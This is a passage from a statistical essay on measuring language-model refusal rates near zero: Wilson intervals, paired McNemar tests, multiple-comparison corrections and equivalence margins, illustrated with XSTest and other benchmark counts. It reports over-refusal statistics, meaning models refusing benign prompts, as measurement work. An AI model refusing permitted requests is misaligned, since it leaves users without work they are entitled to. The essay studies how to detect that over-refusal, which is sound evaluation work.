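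No other choice of counts gives a longer chain. Both limits of the Wilson interval rise with the number of refusals. Any other chain starts at zero or higher, so its first upper limit is at least as high as the one for zero. The interval for its second count must lie above that limit, so its second count can't be lower than the procedure's, which is the smallest count whose interval lies above the upper limit for zero. The same argument applies at every later step, so whenever the other chain can continue, the procedure can too.

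The positions of the levels depend on the refusal count the evaluator starts from. An evaluator who starts at 100 refusals and works down still gets seven levels, at 100, 92, 78, 59, 39, 21 and 7. Levels therefore make poor categories for sorting models. A model with 4 refusals in 100 has an interval of 1.6% to 9.8%, which overlaps the intervals for both 0 and 8, even though those two don't overlap each other.

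Evaluators who rank many models face the same difficulty. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) compared 39 models on *MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration, and checked which neighbours in the ranking had non-overlapping 95% intervals. On question answering, only 2 of the 38 neighbouring pairs did, and 15 models had intervals that overlapped the top model's. The benchmark measures answer quality, not refusals, and its intervals come from a bootstrap. They conclude that readers should treat such rankings as broad tiers. This is sensible, though a tier built around the top model will have a different boundary from one built around the second.

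The seven levels for 100 prompts also cover the whole scale from 0% to 100%, and only the first is below 8%. If every model in a comparison refuses between 0 and 7 of 100 benign prompts, all their intervals overlap the interval for zero. The other six levels are useful only when some models refuse much more often.

### Eight refusals to clear zero

A count clears zero if its Wilson interval excludes the upper limit for zero refusals, u = z²/(n + z²). By the test behind the Wilson interval, this happens when the observed rate k/n is more than 1.96 standard errors above u, using the standard error that u implies. Multiplying by n gives

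k > nu + z × √(nu(1 − u))

Since 1 − u = n/(n + z²), the two terms on the right are equal. Each is nz²/(n + z²), so the condition becomes

k > 2nz²/(n + z²)

For 100 prompts, the right side is 7.4, so at least eight refusals are needed. The right side first exceeds 7 at 40 prompts and approaches 2z², or about 7.7, as n grows. Eight is therefore the smallest count that can be told apart from zero for any set of 40 or more prompts. Sets of 14 to 39 prompts need seven refusals, and a set of ten needs six.

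Those eight refusals make up a smaller share of a larger prompt set: 20% of 40 prompts, 8% of 100, 4% of 200 and 0.8% of 1,000. An evaluator needs 8,000 prompts to tell a score of 0.1% apart from a score of zero.

The threshold is higher when the model with fewer refusals has at least one. With 100 prompts, a model needs ten refusals to be told apart from a model with one. On XSTest's 250 safe prompts, Mistral-7B-Instruct has two full refusals. Another model would need 13 to be told apart from it, and GPT-4 has 16.

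In sets of 400 prompts or more, the next level after eight refusals is 24. An evaluator who wants three levels (0, 8 and 24 refusals) at or below a refusal rate of 1% therefore needs 2,400 prompts.

The rule also applies near 100%. A model that refuses all 100 harmful prompts can be told apart only from models that refuse 92 or fewer. With 1,000 harmful prompts, a model that refuses all of them can be told apart from models that refuse 992 or fewer.

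### The square-root law

The table gives the levels for several sizes of prompt set, along with an approximation, π√n/(2z).

| Prompts | Possible scores | Levels | Refusals at each level | π√n/(2z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 3 | 0, 7, 16 | 3.6 |
| 25 | 26 | 4 | 0, 7, 17, 25 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 51 | 5 | 0, 8, 21, 35, 46 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 101 | 7 | 0, 8, 22, 41, 61, 79, 93 | 8.0 |
| 200 | 201 | 11 | 0, 8, 23, 44, 69, 97, 125, 151, 173, 190, 200 | 11.3 |
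| 250 | 251 | 12 | 0, 8, 23, 45, 72, 102, 133, 164, 193, 217, 236, 248 | 12.7 |
| 400 | 401 | 15 | 0, 8, 24, 47, 76, 110, 147, 186, 226, 265, 301, 333, 360, 381, 395 | 16.0 |

Two of these rows apply to XSTest. Its full set of 250 safe prompts has twelve distinguishable levels, but each type of 25 prompts has only four. GPT-4 gave 13 refusals in one type, well above the seven needed to distinguish it from a model with none. Its other three refusals were spread over the remaining nine types, too few to make that distinction in any of them.

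Going from 50 prompts to 200 raises the number of levels from 5 to 11, and going from 100 to 400 raises it from 7 to 15. So roughly doubling the number of levels requires four times as many prompts. Thirty levels would take about 1,400 prompts.

The reason is that the standard error shrinks with the square root of n. Counting levels is awkward on the ordinary percentage scale because the standard error also depends on the true rate. For 100 prompts, it is 5 percentage points at a rate of 50% but only 1 point at a rate of 1%. Statisticians remove most of this dependence by converting each rate to an angle, a step known as the arcsine transformation:

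φ = arcsin(√p)

The angle runs from 0 at a rate of 0% to π/2, or about 1.57, at a rate of 100%. A small change in p changes φ by 1/(2√(p(1 − p))) times as much. Multiplying this by the standard error of the observed rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), cancels the terms in p:

standard error of φ ≈ 1/(2√n)

On the angle scale, every 95% interval therefore has about the same width, 2z × 1/(2√n) = z/√n. Dividing the length of the scale by this width gives the number of intervals that fit side by side:

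(π/2) ÷ (z/√n) = π√n/(2z) ≈ 0.8√n

For 100 prompts, each Wilson interval is about 0.194 wide on the angle scale. Eight of them would take up 1.55 of the available 1.57, so eight levels would fit if the number of refusals could be a fraction. Because counts are whole numbers, there are small gaps between the intervals. The gaps total about 0.03, more than the space left over, so the eighth level doesn't fit. Across the table, the approximation is at most about one level too high.

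The angle scale also explains why the levels are closer together near zero. On this scale, the distance from 0% to 1% is 0.100 and the distance from 50% to 60% is 0.101, so one percentage point near zero spans about as many standard errors as ten points in the middle. For the same reason, the first two levels for 100 prompts are 8 refusals apart, while neighboring levels in the middle are 20 apart.

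The approximation gives a fairly accurate count of the levels but places those at the ends poorly. If an evaluator uses an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed angle, the upper limit for 0 refusals in 100 prompts is about 1%, compared with 3.7% from the Wilson formula. The same method suggests that four refusals would be enough to distinguish a result from zero refusals.

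The cancellation that makes the standard error constant fails near zero, because it treats the curve of φ against p as a straight line over the range of likely scores, and the curve becomes vertical as p approaches zero. For 100 prompts, the constant standard error should be 0.05. The exact binomial calculation gives about 0.06 for a true rate of 1%. For a true rate of 0.1%, it gives about 0.03, because a model with that rate usually scores exactly zero. An evaluator can use 0.8√n to choose the rough size of a prompt set but should use the Wilson limits to interpret a low score.

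### Distinguishable states in physics

Physicists have studied the same counting problem. A polarizing beam splitter sorts each photon as "horizontal" or "vertical", with a probability that depends on the photon's polarization angle. Estimating that angle from n identical photons is mathematically the same as estimating a refusal rate from n prompts. In 1981 William Wootters defined the statistical distance between two quantum states as the number of distinguishable states between them.

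Levitin, Toffoli and Walton (2018), in *Information and Distinguishability of Ensembles of Identical Quantum States*, describe his criterion. Two states are distinguishable if their average results differ by more than a constant times the sum of their standard deviations. If the constant is 1.96, this is the condition that two intervals don't overlap, apart from Wilson's corrections for small samples. The number of distinguishable states is then proportional to √n and to the angle between the two end states. For two refusal rates p and q, the general formula in *Wootters' distance revisited* becomes

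arccos(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))

which is the difference between the two rates on the arcsine scale.

In *Optimal Information Transfer and Real-Vector-Space Quantum Theory*, Wootters (2013) calculates how much information the photon counts carry about the angle. For large n, the information grows as ½ ln n. Quadrupling n therefore adds ½ ln 4 = ln 2, or one bit, which doubles the number of values the data can separate, in agreement with the square-root law.

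The derivation replaces the binomial distribution with a normal curve. Wootters notes that this works for any probability strictly between 0 and 1 if n is large enough, but the n required depends on the probability. A true refusal rate of 0.1% needs thousands of prompts before the normal curve describes the count well, and no number of prompts is enough for a rate of exactly zero. *State Preparation in Quantum Optics* notes the same limit in its appendix on statistical distance, where the formula for small distances becomes infinite when one of the probabilities is zero.

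In *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*, Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2017) look for the Bayesian prior that lets m tosses of a biased coin convey the most information about its bias. With unlimited tosses this is the smooth Jeffreys prior, but with a finite number the best prior puts all its weight on a finite set of bias values. For a single toss, it puts equal weight on a coin that never lands heads and a coin that always does, so the toss conveys exactly one bit. As the number of tosses grows, more values appear between these two.

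For each possible bias, Mattingly and colleagues calculate how far the results from a coin with that bias would differ, on average, from what the prior predicts. The best prior gives weight only to biases where this difference is at its maximum. With finite data, the difference varies smoothly with the bias and reaches its maximum at only a finite number of points, so the set of these biases is finite.

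They also measure the full range of biases in standard deviations and get a length of π√m for m tosses, or 31.4 for 100 tosses. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so 8.0 intervals fit in that range, the same figure that the arcsine calculation gives for 100 prompts.

The points of the best prior differ from levels, and their number grows faster. Mattingly and colleagues find that the number of points grows roughly as the length to the power 4/3, so quadrupling the tosses multiplies it by about 2.5 while the number of levels doubles. The points become too dense for the data to separate neighbours. In a measurement problem comparable to ten coin tosses, their best prior has five points, whereas a set of ten prompts has two levels, at 0 and 6 refusals.

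The prior is meant to be only as detailed as the data can support, so the true value will probably fall between its points. A model's true refusal rate can likewise fall between levels, since it can be anything from 0% to 100%. The number of levels describes only how finely a prompt set can measure that rate.

### How strict is the criterion?

One could object that the 95% threshold in this definition of resolution is a convention. Levitin and colleagues similarly criticize Wootters's constant as "apparently arbitrary". *Uncertainty in prediction and in inference* describes a similar convention in optics, Rayleigh's criterion, under which two points of light are just distinguishable when their blurred images are a set distance apart.

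Levitin and colleagues replace the constant with a result from Claude Shannon's information theory. For large n, they find that the number of distinguishable values across the whole scale is

√(πn/(2e)) ≈ 0.76√n

For 100 prompts this is 7.6, close to the 8.0 from the arcsine approximation. Intervals with about 96% confidence would give the same number.

This agreement is mostly a coincidence and doesn't justify the choice of 95%. Shannon's theorem assumes that a sender encodes a message in a long series of values and a receiver uses the whole series to correct errors. A single evaluation of one model can't correct errors this way. The formula also fails for small n, as Levitin and colleagues acknowledge. For one prompt it gives 0.76 values, although Mattingly and colleagues show that a single toss can distinguish two.

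The number of levels changes considerably with the confidence level. For 100 prompts, the same procedure gives:

| Confidence level | Smallest count that clears zero | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 11 |
| 90% | 6 | 9 |
| 95% | 8 | 7 |
| 99% | 13 | 6 |

Anyone who quotes a resolution therefore has to give its confidence level. The number of distinguishable rates grows with the square root of n at every level, because changing z changes only the constant factor in π√n/(2z). With 100 prompts, the resolution near zero is coarse at any conventional level. Even at 80% confidence, a score of 3% can't be distinguished from a score of 0%.

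A second objection is that requiring 95% intervals not to overlap is stricter than a test at the 5% level. If two models have rates in the middle of the scale and equal standard errors, their intervals stop overlapping when the observed rates are 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors apart. But the standard error of the difference between two independent rates is only √2 times that of each rate, because the two chance errors partly cancel, so this gap is 2.77 standard errors of the difference. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would occur in about 0.6% of comparisons, not 5%.

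This objection is correct. Two models can differ even when their intervals overlap, and a test that compares them directly can detect a difference with fewer than eight refusals against zero. Requiring separate intervals is stricter, which has some value when an evaluator compares many models at once. With 39 models there are 741 pairs, and a 5% error rate would produce dozens of false differences if the models were all the same. But the number of levels is better for judging a prompt set than for deciding whether two particular models differ.

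In another respect, the number of levels overstates what a prompt set can tell apart. It counts scores whose intervals don't overlap, but a model's score won't always match its true rate. A model with a true rate of 8% has only a 55% chance of refusing eight or more of 100 prompts. If a second model never refuses, the two models' intervals will overlap almost half the time, even though their true rates match the first two levels.

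## When do two models near zero really differ?

Suppose model A refuses none of 100 benign prompts and model B refuses five. Their Wilson intervals, 0% to 3.7% and 2.2% to 11.2%, overlap, which shows that some rates, such as 3%, are plausible for each model taken alone. It doesn't show that the models could easily have the same true rate. If both had a true rate of 3%, A would have a 4.8% chance of refusing none of the prompts and B an 18% chance of refusing five or more. The chance of both happening in the same evaluation is under 1%.

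Arawjo lists comparing overlapping error bars by eye as a common practice that can't show which model is better. The alternative is to calculate an interval for the difference between the two refusal rates or test whether that difference is zero. Methods for doing this give slightly different results near zero. In each example below, model A refuses 0 of 100 prompts and model B refuses k of 100.

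### An interval for the difference

The Wald interval extends to two models by adding their variances:

p̂B − p̂A ± z × √(p̂A(1 − p̂A)/n + p̂B(1 − p̂B)/n)

As with a single model, a count of zero gives a variance of zero, so the formula ignores the uncertainty about A and the interval is too narrow. With k = 4, the interval runs from 0.2 to 7.8 percentage points, which excludes zero, although four refusals are too few to show a difference under any of the better methods below. Peer and Azriel (2023), in *Optimal confidence interval for the difference between proportions*, trace evidence of the formula's poor coverage back to 1985.

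Robert Newcombe compared eleven methods in 1998 and proposed one of his own, which combines the two models' Wilson intervals. Writing l and u for the lower and upper Wilson limits, its ends are

lower = (p̂B − p̂A) − √((p̂B − lB)² + (uA − p̂A)²)

upper = (p̂B − p̂A) + √((uB − p̂B)² + (p̂A − lA)²)

The true difference is smaller than the observed one if B's true rate is below its score, A's is above its score, or both. So the lower limit uses the distances from B's score to its lower Wilson limit and from A's score to its upper one. Because the two errors are independent, we combine the distances by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which is less than their sum. For k = 5, the distances are 2.85 and 3.70 points, which combine to 4.67. The interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 11.2 points and just excludes zero.

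The non-overlap rule from the previous section adds the two distances instead, which in effect assumes that sampling error was at its worst for both models at once. For k = 5 the distances sum to 6.55 points, more than the observed gap of five, so the intervals overlap. The gap doesn't exceed the sum until k = 8, when the distances are 3.89 and 3.70.

The threshold is six with other reasonable intervals. Alan Agresti and Brian Caffo's method adds one imaginary refusal and one imaginary answer to each model's results before applying the Wald formula. For k = 5, its interval is −0.05 to 9.9 points, which just includes zero. *Analysis of two Binomial Proportions in Non-inferiority Confirmatory Trials* (2022) describes a version of Newcombe's interval with a continuity correction, which widens the Wilson limits to allow for counts being whole numbers. That version also excludes zero only when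 k is at least 6.

Newcombe's interval still uses a rule of thumb to reduce two unknown rates to one number. *The Elliptically Optimal Confidence Interval* (2026) applies Wilson's reasoning to both models together. The pairs of true rates that fit the data form an ellipse, and the interval runs from the smallest to the largest difference within it. For very small sets, Peer and Azriel searched by computer for the shortest intervals that guarantee their coverage. With fewer than 15 prompts per model, their intervals were only 1.5% to 5% shorter than the best existing ones, so a better formula can't make up for having too few prompts.

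### Fisher's exact test

The p-value from a significance test is the chance that two models with the same true refusal rate would produce a result at least as uneven as the one observed. By convention, evaluators call a difference statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

Ronald Fisher's exact test takes the total number of refusals as given and considers how they could have been split between the models. If A and B refuse equally often, the k refusals are a random selection from the 200 responses. The chance that all k belong to B is

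C(100, k)/C(200, k) = (100/200) × (99/199) × (98/198) × …

with k factors. Each factor is about one half, so the chance is slightly below (1/2)^k. For k = 5 it is 0.030. A split with all five refusals on A's side would be just as uneven, so the two-sided p-value is twice this, 0.059. For k = 6 it is 0.029, and the test rejects equality.

With five refusals in total, the most uneven split is 5 against 0, and its p-value in Fisher's test is above 0.05. The test therefore can't find a difference between two models that refuse five or fewer of their 200 combined prompts, which makes it very conservative near zero. If both models have a true refusal rate of 3%, it wrongly reports a difference in about 1% of evaluations, below the nominal 5%. Newcombe's interval wrongly excludes zero in about 3%, so it isn't too lenient, even though it excludes zero at k = 5.

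George Barnard proposed a less cautious test in 1945 that doesn't take the total as given. For every true rate that the two models might share, it calculates the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, and reports the largest of these chances as the p-value. Most software measures extremeness by the gap between the rates divided by its standard error. R. D. Boschloo's 1970 version measures it by Fisher's p-value, so Boschloo's p-value is never larger than Fisher's. For k = 5, Barnard's p-value is about 0.03 and Boschloo's is between 0.04 and 0.05, so both tests detect a difference that Fisher's doesn't.

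Fisher objected to Barnard's approach because the total number of refusals gives almost no information about which model refuses more, so he thought the calculation should hold it fixed. Barnard later agreed. But an evaluator fixes the number of prompts, not the number of refusals, so the total would vary across repeated evaluations. Boschloo's test can keep the evaluator from being wrong in more than 5% of those evaluations, and it wastes less data than Fisher's. As with one-sided and two-sided limits, the evaluator has to choose the test before seeing the counts.

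The safety results in *PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) show how these methods work on real counts. The researchers gave four chatbots a description of the user's current state, such as how focused or overloaded the person was, and human raters checked whether the responses met a minimum safety standard. When the prompt included the description and instructions for adapting to it, 6 of 72 responses failed. Without either, 1 of 72 failed.

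The failure rate was six times as high, but the evidence for a difference is weak. The Wilson intervals are 3.9% to 17.0% and 0.2% to 7.5%. The observed difference is 6.9 points, with a Newcombe interval of −0.6 to 15.7 points calculated from the Wilson intervals, and Fisher's p-value is 0.116. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues call the imbalance "hypothesis-generating" and do not claim that the instructions reduce safety. That reading is right, but the result doesn't show that the instructions are safe either, because the Newcombe interval includes an increase of 15 points.

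In their counts by model, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed in 8 of 90 cases and GPT-5.6 Terra in none. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.007, and even the Wilson intervals don't overlap. But each model's 90 cases come from five versions of the prompt that share scenarios, so they may carry less information than 90 independent cases.

### When both models get the same prompts

Fisher's and Barnard's tests treat the two models' prompts as separate samples, but evaluators nearly always give every model the same prompts. Each prompt then has one of four outcomes: both models refuse it, neither does, only A does, or only B does. Prompts that only one model refuses are called discordant, with b the number refused only by A and c the number refused only by B.

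Prompts that both models refuse add one to each total and cancel out of the difference. Prompts that both answer add nothing to either total. The difference between the observed rates is therefore (c − b)/n, and only discordant prompts can show which model refuses more. If the true rates are equal, a discordant prompt is as likely to go one way as the other, like a fair coin. Quinn McNemar built a test on this idea in 1947. With m = b + c discordant prompts, the exact two-sided p-value is

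p = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, s)] × (1/2)^m

where s is the smaller of b and c, and any result above 1 counts as 1. If all the discordant prompts go the same way, s is zero and the formula becomes p = 2 × (1/2)^m. Five such prompts give 0.063 and six give 0.031, so at least six are needed.

The number of prompts n doesn't appear in the formula. Adding 10,000 prompts that both models answer would leave the p-value unchanged but shrink the estimated difference towards zero.

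Pairing results by prompt helps when the models tend to refuse the same prompts. Suppose A refuses 10 of 100 prompts, and B refuses those same 10 and six more. Fisher's test compares 10 refusals with 16 and gives a p-value of about 0.3. McNemar's test uses only the six prompts on which the models differ, all of which B refused, and gives a p-value of 0.031.

When A refuses nothing, there are no shared refusals to remove. Every refusal by B is discordant, so the paired test has almost no advantage over an unpaired one. The table gives the results when A refuses 0 of 100 prompts.

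| B's refusals in 100 | Newcombe interval for the difference (points) | Fisher p | Exact McNemar p | Mid-p McNemar | Wilson intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.4 to 9.8 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.063 | overlap |
| 5 | 0.3 to 11.2 | 0.059 | 0.063 | 0.031 | overlap |
| 6 | 1.1 to 12.5 | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.016 | overlap |
| 7 | 1.9 to 13.7 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.008 | overlap |
| 8 | 2.6 to 15.0 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.004 | separate |

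The mid-p column comes from a modified McNemar test that counts only half the probability of the observed result. When every discordant prompt goes the same way, this halves the p-value to (1/2)^m, so five discordant prompts are enough to bring it below 0.05. The modified test doesn't guarantee an error rate below 5%, since five discordant prompts would all go the same way by luck 6.25% of the time. But the number of discordant prompts varies between evaluations, and with most numbers the error rate is lower. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) conclude in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that the mid-p version is better than the exact one, which they consider overly conservative. Arawjo also recommends the mid-p version, based on simulations of small AI evaluations.

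For an interval, Arawjo recommends a paired method by Douglas Bonett and Robert Price, which adds one imaginary discordant prompt in each direction and then uses a Wald formula. In the running example, this interval excludes zero only when k is at least 6, so it disagrees with the recommended test at k = 5. When the result depends on which of two respectable methods the evaluator chose, the evidence for a difference is weak, and running more prompts would settle the question better than arguing about methods.

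Many papers don't publish results for each prompt, so readers often have only the totals. If one model has no refusals, the totals are enough to calculate the p-value. If both models refuse a few prompts, the totals still give a range of p-values. On XSTest's 250 safe prompts, Mistral-7B-Instruct fully refused 2 and GPT-4 refused 16, which is a significant difference however many of those refusals overlap. If GPT-4 refused both prompts that Mistral refused, the discordant prompts split 14 to 0 and the exact p-value is 0.0001. If it refused neither, they split 16 to 2 and the p-value is 0.0013.

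With larger counts, the totals alone can't show whether two models differ. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents the same 280 chains of 20 programming requests and checked whether the final code passed every hidden test. GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Astra each completed 143 chains, and Kimi K3 completed 127. GLM-5.3-Flash completed 36 chains that Kimi K3 did not, and Kimi K3 completed 20 that GLM-5.3-Flash did not (p = 0.044). GPT-6 Astra completed 47 that Kimi K3 did not, and Kimi K3 completed 31 that GPT-6 Astra did not (p ≈ 0.09). Both gaps are 16 chains, but the second is weaker evidence of a difference because the two models' results differed on more chains, 78 compared with 56.

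### The smallest gap a prompt set can separate

The exact test can reach significance only with at least six discordant prompts, so the smallest observed gap it can detect on n shared prompts is 6/n. That is 6 percentage points for 100 prompts, 2.4 for XSTest's 250 and 0.6 for 1,000. If even one discordant prompt goes the other way, the larger side needs at least eight, because a 7-to-1 split gives a p-value of 0.070 and an 8-to-1 split gives 0.039. The gap must then be at least 7/n.

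Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, worked out this floor for seven benchmarks of AI agents. They used the recorded results of 262 runs to compare every pair of runs within each benchmark, 5,371 pairs in all. They call a pair unresolved if McNemar's test doesn't reject equal success rates. The benchmarks measure task success, but the arithmetic is the same for refusals.

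| Benchmark | Tasks | Floor, 6/n (points) | Unresolved, no correction | Unresolved, Benjamini–Hochberg | Unresolved, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 307 | 2.0 | 21.0% | 21.9% | 36.2% |
| GAIA | 165 | 3.6 | 31.1% | 32.4% | 52.1% |
| SciCode | 65 | 9.2 | 97.7% | 100% | 100% |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 12.0 | 68.1% | 79.8% | 96.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 12.5 | 36.9% | 40.1% | 62.6% |
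| CORE-Bench | 45 | 13.3 | 58.7% | 67.5% | 95.4% |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 18.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On AssistantBench, the best and worst runs differ by 15.2 points, which is less than the floor, so no pair could have passed the test, whatever the pattern of successes. A comparison of refusal rates has the same problem if every model refuses between 0 and 5 of 100 prompts. An evaluator would then find "no significant differences" because the prompt set is too small for any other result.

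The floor also assumes the best case, in which every discordant task favors the same agent, but competing agents often succeed on different tasks. On SWE-bench Verified Mini the floor is 12.5 points, while Srinivasan and Menzies estimate by simulation that the true gap would have to be 20.7 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. The share of unresolved pairs also depends on how far apart the runs are. SWE-bench Verified Mini has a floor as high as TAU-bench Airline's but half as many unresolved pairs.

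### Comparing many models

Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten had the same true rate and each test had a 5% false positive rate, an evaluator would expect about two false differences. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.0011. Ten discordant prompts in one direction give a p-value of 0.0020 and eleven give 0.0010, so the requirement rises from six prompts to eleven. On 100 prompts, the smallest gap that can separate two models becomes 11 percentage points.

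Planning fewer comparisons reduces the number of discordant prompts needed. Testing nine new models only against one existing model takes nine tests instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair, and nine discordant prompts in one direction are then enough for each test.

Two models that both refuse nothing have no discordant prompts, so a test between them can't produce a false positive. Robert Tarone showed in 1990 that a Bonferroni correction can leave out comparisons that could never reach significance. Suppose nine models refuse none of 100 prompts and a tenth refuses nine. The correction can leave out the 36 pairs among the nine models and count only their nine comparisons with the tenth. Each of those has a p-value of 0.0039, below the corrected threshold of 0.0056. A standard Bonferroni correction for all 45 pairs would have missed all nine differences.

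Sture Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer differences. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Juliet Shaffer's refinement, which Arawjo recommends for three or more models, uses the fact that if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. With three models, once one pair differs, at most one of the other two pairs can be truly equal, so those two need no further correction. For sets of at least 30 items, Arawjo also recommends the Romano–Wolf method, which uses resampling to account for the correlation between tests. That correlation is substantial when every model answers the same prompts. With counts of zero, the resampling may have the same problem as the bootstrap.

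All these methods limit the chance of making even one false claim. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg's method instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among the differences reported. The evaluator sorts the 45 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest one that is below 0.05 × (its rank)/45, and reports the differences with that p-value or a smaller one. The threshold rises to 0.011 for the tenth-smallest p-value and 0.022 for the twentieth.

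The results from the ten coding agents show how much the choice matters. Cuadron and Gupta report the counts for Fisher's test, McNemar's test without correction, and Holm's correction. The other rows follow from their published intervals and p-values.

| Criterion | Pairs separated, of 45 |
|---|---|
| Wilson intervals don't overlap | 16 |
| Fisher's test, uncorrected | 20 |
| McNemar's test, uncorrected | 26 |
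| McNemar's test, Benjamini–Hochberg | 23 |
| McNemar's test, Benjamini–Yekutieli | 19 |
| McNemar's test, Holm | 17 |
| McNemar's test, Bonferroni | 17 |

The difference between the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and the runner-up, Claude Opus 5, has an uncorrected p-value of 0.036. It is not significant after any of the four corrections. This is the comparison most readers care about, and an evaluator who had planned only this comparison in advance could have tested it at the full 5% level.

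The Benjamini–Yekutieli method is a stricter form of Benjamini–Hochberg that remains valid however the tests are correlated. It multiplies each adjusted p-value by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. *HistGramBench* (2026), a test of redrawing historical mathematical diagrams, compares six models and allows a false discovery rate of 10%. Benjamini–Hochberg separates 14 of the 15 pairs, including the top two models, whose adjusted p-value is 0.089. For 15 tests the factor is 3.3, so Benjamini–Yekutieli raises that p-value to 0.295, which is above the 10% threshold, and no longer separates the top two.

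The right correction depends on how the result will be used. If a customer may act on a report's claim that one model refuses more than another, a single false claim can do serious harm, so Holm's method fits. If the aim is to pick out models for further testing, a few falsely flagged pairs do little harm, and Benjamini–Hochberg finds more of the real differences.

The non-overlap rule acts as a rough correction for multiple comparisons. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 378 pairs of models. The rule separates 155 of them, and McNemar's test with Holm's correction separates 154. For the coding agents, the counts are 16 and 17. The rule is therefore reasonable for a large table, but it can mislead readers who are comparing only two models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which scores coding models on 100 shared tasks, finds that paired comparisons are much more precise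 than its overlapping intervals suggest.

### Showing that two models are alike

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two models refuse at the same rate. If A and B both refuse none of 100 prompts, Fisher's and McNemar's tests both give a p-value of 1, the weakest possible evidence of a difference. But Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from −3.7 to 3.7 percentage points, so one model could refuse 3% of similar prompts and the other almost none. Using the same prompts for both models doesn't rule this out, because two models that agree on all 100 could still disagree on a few per cent of prompts in the wider population.

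To claim that two models have similar refusal rates, an evaluator has to choose an equivalence margin, the smallest difference that would matter. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One tries to rule out that B's refusal rate exceeds A's by at least the margin, and the other tries to rule out the reverse. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between minus and plus the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on one side, or 10% in total.

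For two scores of 0 in 100, the 90% version of Newcombe's interval runs from −2.6 to 2.6 percentage points. The models therefore count as equivalent if the margin is three points, but not if it is two. Evaluators have to fix the margin in advance, because anyone who chooses it after seeing the interval can always claim equivalence.

A margin should also reflect the rates involved. A five-point margin may be sensible for models that refuse half of all prompts. Near zero, the same margin would make true rates of 0.1% and 4% equivalent, even though one model refuses forty times as often as the other. With a one-point margin, two models that refuse nothing would each need to be tested on at least 268 prompts to be judged equivalent.

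Often only an increase in refusals matters. A developer replacing an old model may need to show only that the new one doesn't refuse much more often, which statisticians call non-inferiority. If the old model refuses none of 100 prompts and the new one refuses one, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the increase is 4.4 points. The new model therefore passes if the largest acceptable increase is five points, but not if it is three.

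Srinivasan and Menzies tested for equivalence as well as difference by counting the pairs whose 90% interval for the difference lay within 10 points of zero. On TAU-bench Airline, 79.8% of pairs were unresolved after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but only 0.2% had intervals inside that margin, so nearly all the unresolved pairs could still differ by more than 10 points. On SciCode, every pair was unresolved and 75.7% were inside the margin, so the runs in most pairs do seem to be within 10 points of each other. The SciCode figure may be too high, because the intervals come from a bootstrap, which Arawjo found overconfident on small sets.

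### Why ratios are unstable near zero

If an old model refused two prompts in 100 and a new one refuses one, the developer could say that the new model refuses half as often. One more refusal by the new model would make the rates equal, and one fewer would make the reduction 100%.

The standard interval for a ratio of two rates works on the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is approximately

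√(1/kA − 1/nA + 1/kB − 1/nB)

Suppose a new model refuses one of 100 prompts and the old model refuses two. The ratio of their refusal rates is one half, and the standard error of its logarithm is √(1/k₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/k₂ − 1/n₂) = 1.22, where k is the number of refusals and n the number of prompts. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.05 to 5.4, so the new model might refuse a twentieth as often as the old one or five times as often. The 1/k terms are much larger than the 1/n terms, so precision depends far more on the number of refusals than on the number of prompts. With 10 refusals against 20 in 1,000 prompts each, the ratio is still one half, and the interval is 0.24 to 1.06, which includes no change. With 50 against 100 in 10,000 prompts each, the interval is 0.36 to 0.70.

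If the old model refused nothing, the ratio of new to old refusals is undefined. Analysts sometimes add a small constant to both counts to avoid dividing by zero, but the ratio then depends on the constant. If the new model refused five prompts, adding 0.5 to each count gives a ratio of 11, and adding 0.1 gives 51.

When only model B refuses, the data put a lower limit on R, the ratio of B's true refusal rate to A's, but no upper limit. If refusals are rare and both models get the same number of prompts, each refusal has probability R/(1 + R) of being B's. When all k refusals are B's, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit for that probability is 0.025^(1/k). Six refusals against none show only that B refuses at least 1.2 times as often as A, and eight against none raise the limit to 1.7.

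Anthropic's published over-refusal rates are 0.09% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.01% for Claude Fable 5, a ratio of nine. If each rate came from 10,000 prompts, the counts would be nine refusals and one, and the same method would give a 95% interval for the ratio from 1.2 to about 390. The difference between the rates, 0.08 percentage points, would have a Newcombe interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.16 points, which is far more useful to someone who wants to know how many extra refusals to expect.

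## Do repeated samples and translations count as more prompts?

Good prompts take time to write, so evaluators often enlarge a small set by running each prompt several times, rewording it or translating it. Suppose a model is given 100 benign prompts ten times each and never refuses. Treating the 1,000 responses as independent prompts gives a Wilson upper limit of 0.38% on the true refusal rate, while counting only the 100 prompts gives 3.7%. The correct limit lies between the two and is usually much closer to 3.7%.

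### What repetition averages out

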